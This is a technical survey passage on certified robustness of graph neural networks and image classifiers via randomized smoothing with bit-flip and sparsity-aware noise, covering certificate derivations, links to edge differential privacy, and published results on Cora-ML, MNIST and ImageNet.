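| Bit flips | Discrete | 92.1 | 77.4 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 35.7 | 20.2 | 9.7 | 3.46 |
| Bit flips | Gaussian | 83.0 | 55.7 | 27.2 | 11.9 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 88.4 | 70.1 | 46.4 | 25.2 | 7.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.38 |

The first two rows differ only in the mathematics of the certificate, and the discrete certificate nearly doubles the average radius. At four flips it adds 40 percentage points. If anything, the comparison favours the Gaussian certificate, because the flip probability of 0.2 gave the best Gaussian certificates on the validation images.

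The zeros in the last columns follow from the formula. With 100,000 samples, even a unanimous vote only shows that the true vote share is at least about 0.99993. At σ = 0.59 that gives R² = 5.1, so the Gaussian certificate can't cover six flips for any image, however stable the network is. The discrete calculation can certify nine flips from the same unanimous vote.

The third row is relevant to the trade-off. Under the same Gaussian certificate, the network that reads real values does better than the one that reads bits, 88.4% against 83.0% at one flip, which is consistent with the idea that rounding discards useful information. But the discrete certificate more than offsets this loss, and the rounded network that uses it does best at every radius. Lee and colleagues did not run the comparison on adjacency matrices, and the result may not carry over to citation graphs, where ones are far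 rarer. Ink covers more than a tenth of a typical MNIST image, while one entry in 495 of Cora-ML's matrix is an edge.

MNIST images are small enough to check every attack of one or two flips. Measured this way, the smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy was 95.4% at one flip and 92.6% at two. The discrete certificate proves 92.1% at one flip but falls 15 points short of the true accuracy at two. The Gaussian certificate falls 12 points short at one flip and 37 at two.

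The discrete method also certified more images on ImageNet, but for a wider mix of reasons. Lee and colleagues trained separate ResNet-50 networks for the two kinds of noise and reported the best result over several noise levels. With one colour value changed, the discrete method certified 53.8% of the images and the Gaussian method 37.2%. With seven changed, the figures were 17.6% and 13.8%. The discrete noise here replaces a colour value with a random choice among the other 255 levels. Rounding Gaussian noise at 0.5 can't produce this, so the theorem doesn't predict the result, and the gap reflects the networks and the noise as well as the certificates. A colour value can also change by less than the full range, so changing r values moves the image by an l2 distance of at most √r, and often much less. Unlike the discrete certificate, the Gaussian one covers small changes to many values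 at once.

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger gap and calls the conversion from l2 to l0 "suboptimal". When an attacker can change any five pixels of an ImageNet photograph, converting a Gaussian certificate guarantees that the correct class stays among the three with the most votes for 9.0% of the images. The paper's own method, which hides most of the pixels from the base classifier, guarantees this for 69.2%. Part of the difference arises because a pixel counts as one change but has three colour values. If each value lies between 0 and 1, changing five pixels can move the image by an l2 distance of up to √15 ≈ 3.9, and Gaussian certificates on ImageNet are already weak at a radius of 3.

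### Flipped edges and added noise in privacy

Researchers who want to keep a graph's edges private face a similar choice between flips and real-valued noise. The standard requirement is ε-edge differential privacy. A random procedure meets it if, for any two graphs that differ in one edge, no set of outcomes is more than e^ε times as probable for one graph as for the other. When ε is small, an observer can learn little about any single edge from the output.

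*LinkTeller* compares two procedures that meet this requirement. The first, EdgeRand, selects each entry of the adjacency matrix with probability s and replaces the selected entries with fair coin tosses. Half of the tosses leave the entry as it was, so the flip probability is p = s/2. This is randomized response, a survey technique in which each person sometimes gives a random answer so that no single answer is incriminating. It satisfies

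ε = ln(2/s − 1) = ln((1 − p)/p).

Rounded Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 is therefore EdgeRand with s = 0.317 and ε = 1.67. Without the rounding, no finite ε is possible, because the likelihood ratio between an edge and a non-edge grows without limit as the noisy value increases.

The privacy condition leads directly to a robustness certificate. Take as the set of outcomes all noisy graphs on which the winning class loses the vote. It has probability 1 − p_A on the clean graph, and each flip can multiply that by e^ε at most. After r flips the vote share is therefore at least

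1 − e^(rε) · (1 − p_A).

For ε = 1.67 and p_A = 0.99, the formula gives 0.95 for one flip and 0.72 for two, the same as the exact discrete calculation. For three flips it gives a negative number, while the exact answer is 0.37. Laplacian noise of scale λ has ε = 1/λ, and setting the formula equal to one half gives the Laplacian radius, −λ · log(2(1 − p_A)). According to Cohen and colleagues, Lecuyer and colleagues introduced smoothing under the name PixelDP, with guarantees from differential privacy. Cohen and colleagues dropped that name because their tighter Gaussian analysis did not use differential privacy.

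Differential privacy has its own version of the rounding argument. Processing a private output leaves it at least as private, so rounding can lower ε but never raise it. For Laplacian noise with λ = 0.5, rounding lowers ε from 2 to 1.49.

The drawback of EdgeRand is that it adds many false edges. At ε = 1 the flip probability is 0.27, so more than a quarter of all pairs end up joined, however sparse the graph was. On Cora-ML that is about a million false edges, and on larger graphs the matrix may no longer fit in memory. The second procedure, LapGraph, avoids this by keeping only the largest entries after adding Laplacian noise. It uses a small part of the privacy budget to get a noisy estimate of the number of edges, which determines how many entries to keep. Keeping the largest entries is also a form of rounding, but the cut-off adapts to the graph and is far above 0.5 for a sparse one.

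LapGraph restores the density of the graph but not the edges. At ε = 2, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, EdgeRand would turn Cora-ML into a graph with about 477,000 edges, 7,030 of them real. LapGraph would return about 7,981 edges, about 118 of them real. In both cases, 1.5% of the edges are real. The shares agree because both procedures almost reach a limit that *LinkTeller* proves. When an attacker tries to recover edges from a private network, the share of correct guesses is at most e^ε times the density of the graph, or 1.5% for Cora-ML at ε = 2. The theorem assumes that the density is the only prior knowledge about a pair of nodes, so a classifier that also uses the papers' words could do better.

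The private procedures perturb the graph once, then train the network and answer every query on that noisy copy, so further queries reveal nothing more about the edges. A smoothed classifier instead draws up to 100,000 independent noisy copies of the graph. Each copy alone is just as private, but the privacy losses add up, and anyone who saw all the copies could recover the original graph by taking the majority value of each entry.

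## Bit-flip noise and its certificate

A program that wants the effect of rounded Gaussian noise can flip the bits directly. For each pair of nodes i it makes a Bernoulli draw, a number ε_i that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The noisy copy is

φ(x) = x ⊕ ε.

A draw of 0 leaves the pair unchanged, while a draw of 1 removes the edge if there is one and adds an edge if there isn't. Since x has one entry per pair, the adjacency matrix stays symmetric, and every noisy copy is a graph that the base classifier can take as input without modification. Jia et al. and Wang et al. define their noise the same way but use the probability of keeping an entry, β = 1 − p.

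Only values of p below one half are useful. At p = 1/2 every possible graph is equally likely whatever the original was, so no attack on the edges can change the vote, but the copies also contain no information about the edges. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, certified accuracy at β = 0.5 did not depend on the number of flips, because the network had only the node features left to use. A value above one half is equivalent to flipping with probability 1 − p and then inverting the whole graph, so it adds nothing.

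### Sorting the noisy graphs into groups

An attack changes exactly r entries of the clean graph x to produce the attacked graph x̃. Any noisy graph z could have come from either of them. When we compare how likely x and x̃ are to produce z, only the r attacked entries matter, because x and x̃ agree on every other entry and the noise gives that entry its value in z with the same probability in both cases.

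Let q be the number of these r entries in which z differs from x. If z came from the clean graph, the noise flipped q of them and kept r − q. The attacked graph has the opposite value in each of these entries, so if z came from there, the noise flipped r − q and kept q. Each group of noisy graphs with the same q therefore has the probabilities

P(q from clean) = C(r, q) · p^q · (1 − p)^(r − q),

P(q from attacked) = C(r, q) · p^(r − q) · (1 − p)^q,

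where C(r, q) is the number of ways to choose q entries out of r. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

((1 − p)/p)^(r − 2q).

All graphs in a group have the same ratio, which falls as q rises. A noisy graph with q = 0 matches the clean graph on every attacked entry, so it is the strongest evidence that the noise was applied to the clean graph, while one with q = r is the strongest evidence that it was applied to the attacked graph.

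The certificate requires finding the worst base classifier that still has the observed vote share on the clean graph. Lee and colleagues simplify the search by noting that the vote share under either input depends only on the fraction of each group that votes for the winning class, not on which noisy graphs in the group do. A classifier therefore reduces to r + 1 fractions, one for each group.

The worst choice fills the groups in order, starting with q = 0, until the fractions account for the whole vote share. If a classifier instead has votes in one group while part of a group with a higher ratio is unused, moving some votes to the higher-ratio group while keeping the clean share fixed lowers the attacked share, so that classifier wasn't the worst one. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma applied to groups. If the filled groups have more than half the probability under the attacked graph, no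 attack with r flips can take away the majority, because the calculation doesn't depend on which entries the attacker flips.

### Three flips at a vote share of 0.99

For the running example, p = 0.159 and p_A = 0.99. The last column gives the fraction of each group that the worst classifier assigns to the winning class.

| Flips r | Group q | Probability from clean | Probability from attacked | Likelihood ratio | Fraction used |
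|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 5.30 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.19 | 94% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.708 | 0.025 | 28.1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.708 | 0.036 | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.596 | 0.004 | 149 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.064 | 5.30 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.064 | 0.337 | 0.19 | 91% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.596 | 0.007 | 0% |

With one flip, the group q = 0 supplies 0.841 of the required 0.99. The remaining 0.149 has to come from the group q = 1 and takes up 94% of it. Under the attacked graph, these votes total 0.159 + 0.94 × 0.841 = 0.95, so the class easily keeps its majority.

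With two flips, the groups q = 0 and q = 1 supply 0.975, and the remaining 0.015 comes from 60% of the group q = 2. The attacked share is 0.025 + 0.267 + 0.60 × 0.708 = 0.72, which is still a majority.

Three flips cannot be certified. Under the clean graph, groups q = 0 and q = 1 account for 0.932 of the winning class's probability, and 91% of group q = 2 accounts for the rest. The worst classifier therefore never has to vote for the winning class in group q = 3, which has a probability of only 0.004 under the clean graph but 0.596 under the attacked one. The winning class's probability under the attacked graph is then 0.004 + 0.064 + 0.91 × 0.337 = 0.37, which is too low to certify three flips, so the certified radius is two.

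### The vote share each flip requires

The guaranteed share rises with p_A, so for each r there is a smallest vote share that certifies r flips. A program can compute these thresholds once and look them up for every input, as Lee and colleagues' algorithm does. For the same reason, a statistical lower bound on p_A is good enough, since underestimating p_A can never increase the certified radius.

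| Flips certified | Vote share needed at p = 0.159 | Vote share needed at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9057 | 0.8750 |
| 2 | 0.9822 | 0.9688 |
| 3 | 0.9966 | 0.9922 |
| 4 | 0.99937 | 0.9928 |
| 5 | 0.99937 | 0.9970 |

At first, each extra flip divides the share of votes that the winning class may lose by (1 − p)/p, which is 5.3 in the first column and 4 in the second. In this range the requirement is

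1 − p_A < ½ · (p/(1 − p))^r,

which is the condition that differential privacy gives. The privacy formula therefore loses nothing as long as (1 − p)^r is at least one half, even though it understates the guaranteed share once that share drops below one half.

Certifying one more flip sometimes requires almost no increase in the vote share on the clean graph, as with the fifth flip at p = 0.159 and the fourth at p = 0.2. To overturn the vote, a hostile classifier must withhold it on half of the attacked samples, but it can do so on only a small share of the clean samples. It therefore starts with samples where the noise leaves all r attacked entries unchanged, since these are the rarest under the clean graph. With four flips at p = 0.159, they make up just over 50% of the attacked samples, which is enough. With five they make up only 42%, so the classifier must also withhold its vote on samples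 where the noise has undone one of the attacker's flips. Those are more common under the clean graph, so they use up the allowed share much faster.

The MNIST results of Lee and colleagues show this effect. At p = 0.2, their certified accuracy falls by more than 23 points from two flips to three, but by only 1.5 points from three to four. An image that reaches the vote share needed for three flips nearly always also reaches the share needed for four.

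### The classifier that attains the bound

The certificate is tight, which can be proved from the table for three flips. Suppose an attacker adds citations between three pairs of papers, and the base classifier looks only at those pairs and counts how many have an edge. It votes for the true topic if it finds zero or one edge, votes for the true topic 91% of the time if it finds two, and votes for another topic if it finds three. Its vote share for the true topic is 0.99 on the clean graph and 0.37 on the attacked graph, so the smoothed classifier changes its answer. This classifier is a counterexample to any proof of a radius of three that uses only the vote share.

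A deterministic classifier can also produce the 91% by using other entries of the noisy graph as its source of randomness. For example, it can check whether a certain combination of flips occurred elsewhere, and with nearly four million entries it can match the fraction very closely. Jia and colleagues construct the same kind of counterexample for every attack beyond the certified radius, using a community detection algorithm instead of a classifier.

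A real graph neural network isn't built around the three pairs an attacker will choose, and it combines evidence from thousands of others, so it may be far more stable. In Lee and colleagues' exhaustive search on MNIST, about one image in seven was safe against all 306,936 pairs of flips but had too few votes for a certificate at that radius.

The gap may well be larger at higher radii, since the worst-case classifier can coordinate its votes over more entries, but Cora-ML is too large to check this with a similar search. Jia et al. and Wang et al. both suggest using information about the particular algorithm to improve the guarantee, which would then hold only for that algorithm.

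### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the rule of one half remains valid but is no longer tight. A better certificate also uses an upper bound p_B on the vote share of every other class.

Wang and colleagues work out this version for the same noise. They fill the groups, starting with the highest ratio, until they have used up p_A. This gives the lowest possible share of the winning class after the attack. They then fill the groups again, starting with the lowest ratio, until they have used up p_B, which gives the highest possible share of a rival. If the winning class's lowest share is larger than the rival's highest share, the answer cannot change.

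For example, suppose p = 0.159 and a paper's predicted topic gets 90% of the votes, while no other topic gets more than 4%. After one flip, the predicted topic is guaranteed only 47% of the votes, so the two-class rule cannot certify the prediction against even one flip. The multi-class rule can, because no other topic can get more than 21%.

Wang and colleagues prove that this certificate is also tight under three conditions. p_A must be at least as large as p_B, their sum must be at most 1, and the remaining votes must fit into the other classes without any class exceeding p_B. In the example, 10% of the votes have to fit into classes that hold at most 4% each, so there must be at least three rivals. Bojchevski and colleagues had already used a multi-class certificate, but Wang and colleagues point out that it came without a formal proof of tightness. The new proof covers the case where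 edges and non-edges have the same flip probability.

Using the extra information loosens each bound. All the bounds must hold at once, so the program divides the permitted error rate α by the number of classes and computes each bound with the smaller value. With seven classes and 99,100 votes out of 100,000, this lowers p_A by about 0.0002. That can matter when a class only just reached a threshold and all the votes against it go to one rival. Bojchevski and colleagues found the multi-class version better in most but not all of their experiments.

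### From trillions of regions to r + 1

The derivation above needs only r + 1 groups, but Lee and colleagues, who introduced the noise, originally used many more. They sorted the noisy inputs into regions by how many entries differ from the clean input and how many differ from the attacked one. They counted over all d entries, so there can be up to (d + 1)² regions, or about 16 trillion on Cora-ML. Counting the noisy inputs in each region takes a number of steps proportional to d³, or about 6 × 10¹⁹.

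The probability of any single noisy input is also far too small for an ordinary floating-point number, because it is a product of d factors. Logarithms would avoid the underflow, but Lee and colleagues warn that the rounding errors then become uncontrollable, and a certificate with an unknown error is no longer a proof. They used exact arithmetic with very large integers instead. The calculation took less than a second on MNIST, but for ImageNet, where d = 150,528, it took about four days for each noise level and radius. A user has to do this only once, since the resulting threshold holds for every image of that size.

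Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues sorted the noisy graphs by likelihood ratio instead. The ratio is a power of (1 − p)/p, and for a vector of n entries the exponent lies between −n and n, which gives 2n + 1 regions, or about 7.9 million for Cora-ML. Their formula for a region's probability sums over every possible number of flips among the entries that the attacker left alone.

Most of these regions are empty because, with r attacked entries, the exponent can only be r, r − 2, r − 4 and so on down to −r. Only r + 1 of the 2n + 1 regions contain any graphs, and they are exactly the groups used above. The long sum in the formula is also unnecessary, because it adds the probabilities of everything the noise could do to the untouched entries, and these total 1.

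Bojchevski and colleagues made this simplification explicit. They drop the untouched entries at the start, so the calculation involves only r, p and the vote share and doesn't depend on the graph's size. Two flips require the same vote share on a graph with a hundred nodes as on one with a million. Because the ratio falls steadily with q, the program doesn't have to sort the groups. It starts at q = 0 and stops when it has used up the vote share.

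On ImageNet, Bojchevski and colleagues obtained the same certified accuracies as Lee and colleagues, with a running time of 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days. Colour values have more than two categories, which raises the number of regions to 2r + 1. Collecting votes takes as long as before, because every certificate needs the same noisy copies, and it now accounts for nearly all the computation. Bojchevski and colleagues needed less than 25 minutes to certify all the test nodes of Cora-ML with a graph convolutional network, and spent most of that time estimating the vote shares.

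### Bounding the divergence instead

Before this simplification, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) had found another way to avoid the long calculation. They measure how far the noise around an attacked input can lie from the noise around the clean one, and reduce that difference to a single number called an f-divergence. For the clean distribution μ and the attacked distribution ν it is

D_f(ν‖μ) = Σ μ(z) · f(ν(z)/μ(z)),

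where the sum runs over all noisy inputs z, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t · log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory. As *CRFL* (2021) explains in its account of the framework, the certificate then considers every distribution within a given divergence of μ, and convex optimization finds the one that is worst for the winning class.

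The Kullback–Leibler divergence is easy to compute for bit flips because it adds up over independent entries. Each attacked entry contributes (1 − 2p) · ln((1 − p)/p), which is 1.14 at p = 0.159. Lowering a vote share of 0.99 to one half requires a divergence of at least 1.61. One flip stays below this limit, but two flips reach 2.28, so the certificate covers only one flip, while the exact calculation covers two. After one flip, the certificate guarantees a vote share of 0.61, compared with 0.95 from the exact calculation.

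The bound is loose because the single number leaves out too much. Many distributions have a divergence of 1.14 from the clean noise, and most of them are not bit-flip noise around any graph. The optimization guards against all of them. Another choice of f may give a better bound, but on ImageNet the published results show a similar loss:

| Certificate | Time | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes |
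|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-divergence (Dvijotham and colleagues) | 28 ms | 36% | 22% | 14% | 0% |
| All entries (Lee and colleagues) | 4 days | 54% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| Attacked entries only (Bojchevski and colleagues) | 2.5 ms | 54% | 34% | 24% | 18% |

Bojchevski and colleagues took the figures in the first two rows from the original papers, so differences between the trained networks may explain part of the accuracy gap. The times cover only computing the certificate from the vote share. At least for independent bit flips, the divergence method no longer has the speed advantage that once justified its looser bounds.

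A looser bound remains useful where nobody can list the likelihood ratios. *CRFL* applies it to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, and adds the noise to the model's parameters instead of its input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) considers noise on training data that mixes a very large number of possible cases. The exact method works there only for simple kinds of noise, and each change to the noise or the attacker's abilities would require a new derivation by hand. The looser bound is the practical choice there because it adapts to such changes.

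### Certified community detection

To certify community detection, Jia and colleagues choose a set of victim nodes and ask whether the algorithm puts all of them in the same community. The answer on each noisy graph is one vote. The rule of one half is tight because the only possible answers are yes and no.

The certificate then covers both splitting attacks, on victims from the same community, and merging attacks, on victims from different ones. The algorithm in the experiments was Louvain's method, which builds communities step by step so as to increase modularity, a score that is high when groups have many more internal links than chance would produce. There were three graphs with known communities:

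| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Communities | An edge means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1,005 | 25,571 | 42 | two members of a research institution exchanged email |
| DBLP | 317,080 | 1,049,866 | 13,477 | two computer scientists wrote a paper together |
| Amazon | 334,863 | 925,872 | 75,149 | customers often buy two products together |

The standard setting was β = 0.7 (a flip probability of 0.3), 10,000 noisy graphs, α = 0.001 and two victims. For splitting attacks, Jia and colleagues drew two random sets of victims from each community that was large enough. For merging attacks, they drew 1,000 sets, with each victim from a different community. Certified accuracy at a given number of flips is the share of sets for which the smoothed method provably gives the right answer.

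More noise lowered the accuracy without an attack but made accuracy fall more slowly as the number of flips grew. More samples raised accuracy at every number of flips, because they tighten the bound on the vote share. The confidence level hardly mattered once it was high. With 10,000 samples, even a unanimous vote only shows that the true share is above 0.9993, which at p = 0.3 certifies at most 14 flips for any graph and any algorithm.

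Larger sets of victim nodes were harder to certify against splitting and easier to certify against merging, because a single node in a different community is enough for the set to count as split. Neither certified accuracy is informative alone, because an algorithm that puts every node in its own community would have perfect certified accuracy against merging, and one that never divides the graph would have perfect certified accuracy against splitting.

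The guarantee also covers only the chosen victim nodes. Jia and colleagues leave open how to get a full set of communities from the smoothed method. They suggest growing each community one node at a time, adding nodes that often share a community with its current members under the noise. They expect some loss of accuracy compared with the original algorithm. They also caution against aiming for very large radii, because enough new edges may change which nodes really belong together, and the answer should then change too.

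The attack setting limits how far these results carry over to whole graphs. In each graph, Jia and colleagues picked 100 random nodes for the attacker to control and let the attacker change only the 4,950 possible edges among them. At p = 0.3, noise on these pairs adds nearly 1,500 false edges, about 30 per controlled node. In DBLP, fewer than one victim pair in 1,500 would include a controlled node, so the noise would affect most victims only indirectly, if at all. In Email, about one victim pair in five would include one.

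If noise were applied to all of DBLP's roughly 50 billion pairs of nodes, each noisy copy would contain some 15 billion false edges alongside about 735,000 of the million real ones. The experiment was presumably feasible only because the noise was limited to the attacker's 4,950 pairs. A certificate against an attacker who can link any two authors would require noise on every pair.

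## Separate flip probabilities for edges and non-edges

Lowering the flip probability reduces the number of false edges, but a sparse graph needs such a low probability that the certificate becomes almost worthless. For Cora-ML at p = 0.01, Bojchevski and colleagues report that the noise adds about 79,000 false entries to the full matrix, which lists every pair twice. Each paper therefore gains about 28 false neighbours on top of its five or six real ones.

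Even at that noise level, certifying one flip requires a vote share of 0.995, so 0.99 isn't enough. With a share of 0.99, p must be at least 0.0196 to certify one flip, which gives each paper 55 false neighbours. False edges outnumber real ones unless p falls to about 0.002. At that level, certifying one flip requires a vote share of 0.999, and certifying two requires 0.999998, which even a unanimous vote over a million noisy copies can't establish.

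### Two probabilities and two budgets

Nearly all the damage comes from the added edges. Deleting 60% of Cora-ML's edges removes about 4,800 of them and leaves a sparse graph, while adding 60% of the missing edges creates about 2.4 million. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two probabilities. Their sparsity-aware noise changes entry i with probability

p_minus if x_i = 1, which deletes an edge,

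p_plus if x_i = 0, which adds one.

Setting p_plus = p_minus gives the equal flip probabilities used by Lee and colleagues. If the two probabilities add up to 1, a noisy copy contains the edge with probability p_plus whether or not the original did, so the copies contain no information about the original edges. Useful settings keep the sum below 1. Later schemes use this noise as a component. For example, *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses it as the lower of two layers of randomness.

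The noise now depends on the data, so an attack that changes the graph also changes the noise. If an attacker adds an edge, the noise deletes it with probability p_minus, and if an attacker deletes an edge, the noise restores it with probability p_plus. Additions and deletions therefore affect the vote differently, so the certificate needs the separate budgets r_a and r_d.

### The groups under unequal flips

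As before, q is the number of attacked entries in which a noisy graph differs from the clean one. If the noisy graph came from the clean graph, each of the r_a entries where the attacker added an edge differs with probability p_plus, and each of the r_d entries where the attacker deleted one differs with probability p_minus. So q is the number of heads in r_a tosses of one biased coin and r_d tosses of another. Statisticians call this a Poisson-binomial distribution:

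P(q from clean) = Σ_i C(r_a, i) · p_plus^i · (1 − p_plus)^(r_a − i) · C(r_d, q − i) · p_minus^(q − i) · (1 − p_minus)^(r_d − q + i).

The sum runs over i, the number of differences at added edges. The same formula holds for the attacked graph, with 1 − p_minus in place of p_plus and 1 − p_plus in place of p_minus, because an added edge remains after the noise with probability 1 − p_minus and a deleted edge stays absent with probability 1 − p_plus.

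The likelihood ratio is

(p_plus/(1 − p_minus))^(q − r_d) · (p_minus/(1 − p_plus))^(q − r_a).

Two noisy graphs with the same q can differ from the clean graph in different places, one at an added edge and the other at a deleted one. They still have the same ratio, because each further difference divides it by

(1 − p_plus)(1 − p_minus)/(p_plus · p_minus)

in either case. With p_plus = 0.01 and p_minus = 0.6, this factor is 66. The certificate therefore still needs only r_a + r_d + 1 groups, and the worst classifier fills them in the same order, starting at q = 0.

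### Seven deletions or three additions

With p_plus = 0.01, p_minus = 0.6 and a vote share of 0.99, the two-class rule guarantees the following shares after an attack that only deletes or only adds edges:

| Flips | Guaranteed share, deletions only | Guaranteed share, additions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
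| 6 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The certificate covers seven deletions or three additions. The limits differ because a single noisy copy gives the worst-case classifier different evidence of a deletion than of an addition. If the attacker deletes an edge, the only evidence is that the edge is missing. It is missing from 99% of the noisy copies of the attacked graph, but the noise also removes it from 60% of the copies of the clean graph, so its absence is only 1.65 times as likely after the attack. If the classifier withholds its vote on 1% of the clean copies, all of them missing the edge, it loses only 1.65% of the votes on the attacked copies.

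An added edge is far easier to detect. It survives in 40% of the attacked copies and appears by chance in 1% of the clean ones, so it is 40 times as likely to be present after the attack. A classifier that withholds its vote whenever it sees the edge has a vote share of 0.99 on the clean graph and 0.60 on the attacked one. Raising p_minus hides the attacker's edges more often but also removes more real edges. Such edges become common in clean copies only with a higher p_plus, which fills the graph with false ones.

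An attacker may also combine additions and deletions. One addition and six deletions leave a guaranteed share of 0.51, still a majority, but two additions and one deletion leave only 0.44. The certified radius is therefore two if the attacker can divide the flips freely, although the certificate covers three additions alone or seven deletions alone. Papers often report each radius with the other budget set to zero, which gives little information about mixed attacks.

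A mixed budget can be described by giving edge insertions and deletions different weights. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the certificate to graph edit distances, which add up the weights of all insertions and deletions. Suppose adding a link has weight 1 and deleting someone else's link has weight 3. Two additions and a deletion then have a total weight of 5, and the guarantee covers every attack with a total weight of up to 3, instead of up to 2 when both changes have weight 1.

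### Noise that only deletes edges

With p_plus = 0 the noise adds no false edges at all, and the calculation becomes short enough to do by hand. A noisy graph that contains one of the edges the attacker deleted can only have come from the clean graph. One that contains an edge the attacker added can only have come from the attacked graph. The remaining noisy graphs contain none of the attacked edges, and they arise with probability p_minus^(r_d) from the clean graph and p_minus^(r_a) from the attacked one. The worst classifier gives its votes first to the noisy graphs that only the clean graph can produce, so the class keeps at least

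p_minus^(r_a) · (1 − (1 − p_A)/p_minus^(r_d))

of the vote after the attack.

For p_minus = 0.8 and p_A = 0.99, this gives 0.556 after 17 deletions and 0.445 after 18, so the certificate covers 17 deletions. For additions, it gives 0.507 after three and 0.406 after four, so the certificate covers three. That limit would still be three if p_A were 1. After four additions, at least one added edge survives in 59% of the noisy copies. Noisy copies of the clean graph never contain these edges, so a worst-case classifier could assign every copy that does to another class without lowering its vote share on the clean graph.

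Certifying ten edge additions with deletion-only noise would require p_minus above 0.933. The average paper in Cora-ML would then keep only about 0.4 links in each noisy copy, so the base classifier would have to rely almost entirely on the papers' words.

Raising p_plus to 0.01 while keeping p_minus at 0.8 lets a vote share of 0.99 certify seven additions instead of three, because an extra edge might now be noise. This much noise is tolerable in a paper's words, but on Cora-ML's edges it again gives each paper 28 false neighbours. A p_plus small enough to keep the graph sparse makes false edges so rare that an added edge is again almost proof of an attack. This is the main reason additions remain hard to certify on sparse graphs.

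In many applications, an attacker can also add edges more easily than remove them, as Bojchevski and colleagues note. Most nodes have few neighbours, so a handful of added links to nodes of another class can outweigh the real ones.

### Checking a graph that may already contain an attack

The large deletion radius is still useful against added edges if the attack has already happened. Suppose an attacker inserted up to 17 edges into the observed graph. Deleting those edges would recover the unknown clean graph, so if the certificate at the observed graph covers 17 deletions, the smoothed classifier makes the same prediction on both graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues consider this the purpose of certifying deletions in many applications.

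This guarantee is weaker than one computed in advance for additions, which would rule out a successful attack. The attacker can still change the prediction, but then the smoothed classifier has no certificate for that many deletions on the altered graph. The user then knows not to trust the answer but doesn't learn the right one. An attacker can also remove the certificate without changing the prediction. The argument also assumes that the attacker inserted the edges after training.

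### Results for the words in the papers

The published table of average radii covers node features. Each paper in Cora-ML contains about 51 of the 2,879 dictionary words, a density of 1.8%, so the features are also sparse, though about nine times denser than the edges. Bojchevski and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network on noisy inputs and certified it using a million noisy copies, with α = 0.01. The table gives the largest certified number of word changes, averaged over all nodes. The last two columns give the two-class rule's results at a vote share of 0.99.

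| Noise on the words | Deletions, measured | Additions, measured | Deletions at 0.99 | Additions at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal flips, p = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 1 | 1 |
| p_plus = 0.01, p_minus = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 | 7 | 3 |
| p_plus = 0.01, p_minus = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 | 18 | 7 |
| p_plus = 0, p_minus = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 | 17 | 3 |

When the two flip probabilities were equal, 0.1 was the highest value that kept reasonable accuracy. At that value, flipping adds about 283 false words to each paper, compared with 28 at p_plus = 0.01. Randomized ablation, which hides entries instead of flipping them, reached an average of 2.01 when it kept a fifth of the entries.

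The last two rows show the effect of noise that no longer adds words. The average number of certified deletions rises from 12.65 to 18.66, although the change should barely affect deletions at a fixed vote share. The network's predictions probably agree more often across noisy samples when no false words are present, which raises the vote shares. The average for additions falls from 4.94 to 2.14 because deletion-only noise can't certify more than three additions for any node.

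Noise on the words has little effect on accuracy without an attack, which differed by at most two percentage points across the settings compared. The noise sometimes improved it. Bojchevski and colleagues compare this effect to dropout, a standard training technique that hides random parts of the input so that a network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Accuracy is more sensitive to noise on the edges, and it falls as their flip probabilities rise.

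They also tried training the smoothed classifier directly, by averaging predictions over up to 100 noisy copies in each step, but this worked no better than using a single copy. They suggest this is because a single noisy graph already affects the predictions for many nodes, whereas a noisy image affects only one prediction.

### Results for edges

Bojchevski and colleagues compared the graph convolutional network (GCN) with two other architectures. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. APPNP first predicts a class from each node's own features, then spreads the predictions through the graph using a method based on PageRank. For changes to words, GAT had more certified nodes than the other two. For changes to edges, the order was reversed, and APPNP had more certified nodes than GCN and GAT.

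Certifying these models against changes to edges was harder than against changes to words, and edge additions were hardest. Deletion-only noise considerably increased the share of nodes certified against deletions. Still, Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the models is really robust, especially to changes in the graph's structure.

*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* applies the same certificate to edges and gives average radii for Cora-ML, counting only the nodes that the smoothed classifier gets right:

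| Model | Edges added | Edges deleted | Accuracy of the base classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.09 | 5.02 | 80.6% |
| GCN | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% |
| APPNP | 0.47 | 5.53 | 84.1% |
| Soft Medoid with graph diffusion | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0% |

The paper's own method, the Soft Medoid, replaces the weighted sum over neighbours with an average that gives little weight to neighbours whose features lie far from the rest. Outliers are hard to identify among only two or three neighbours, so the model first applies graph diffusion, which adds weighted links to other nearby nodes. The combination more than triples the GCN's radius for additions and lowers accuracy by about five points, but the radius still averages less than one added edge.

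Defences aimed at known attacks did worse. One that removes edges between papers that share few words had an average radius of only 0.02 for additions.

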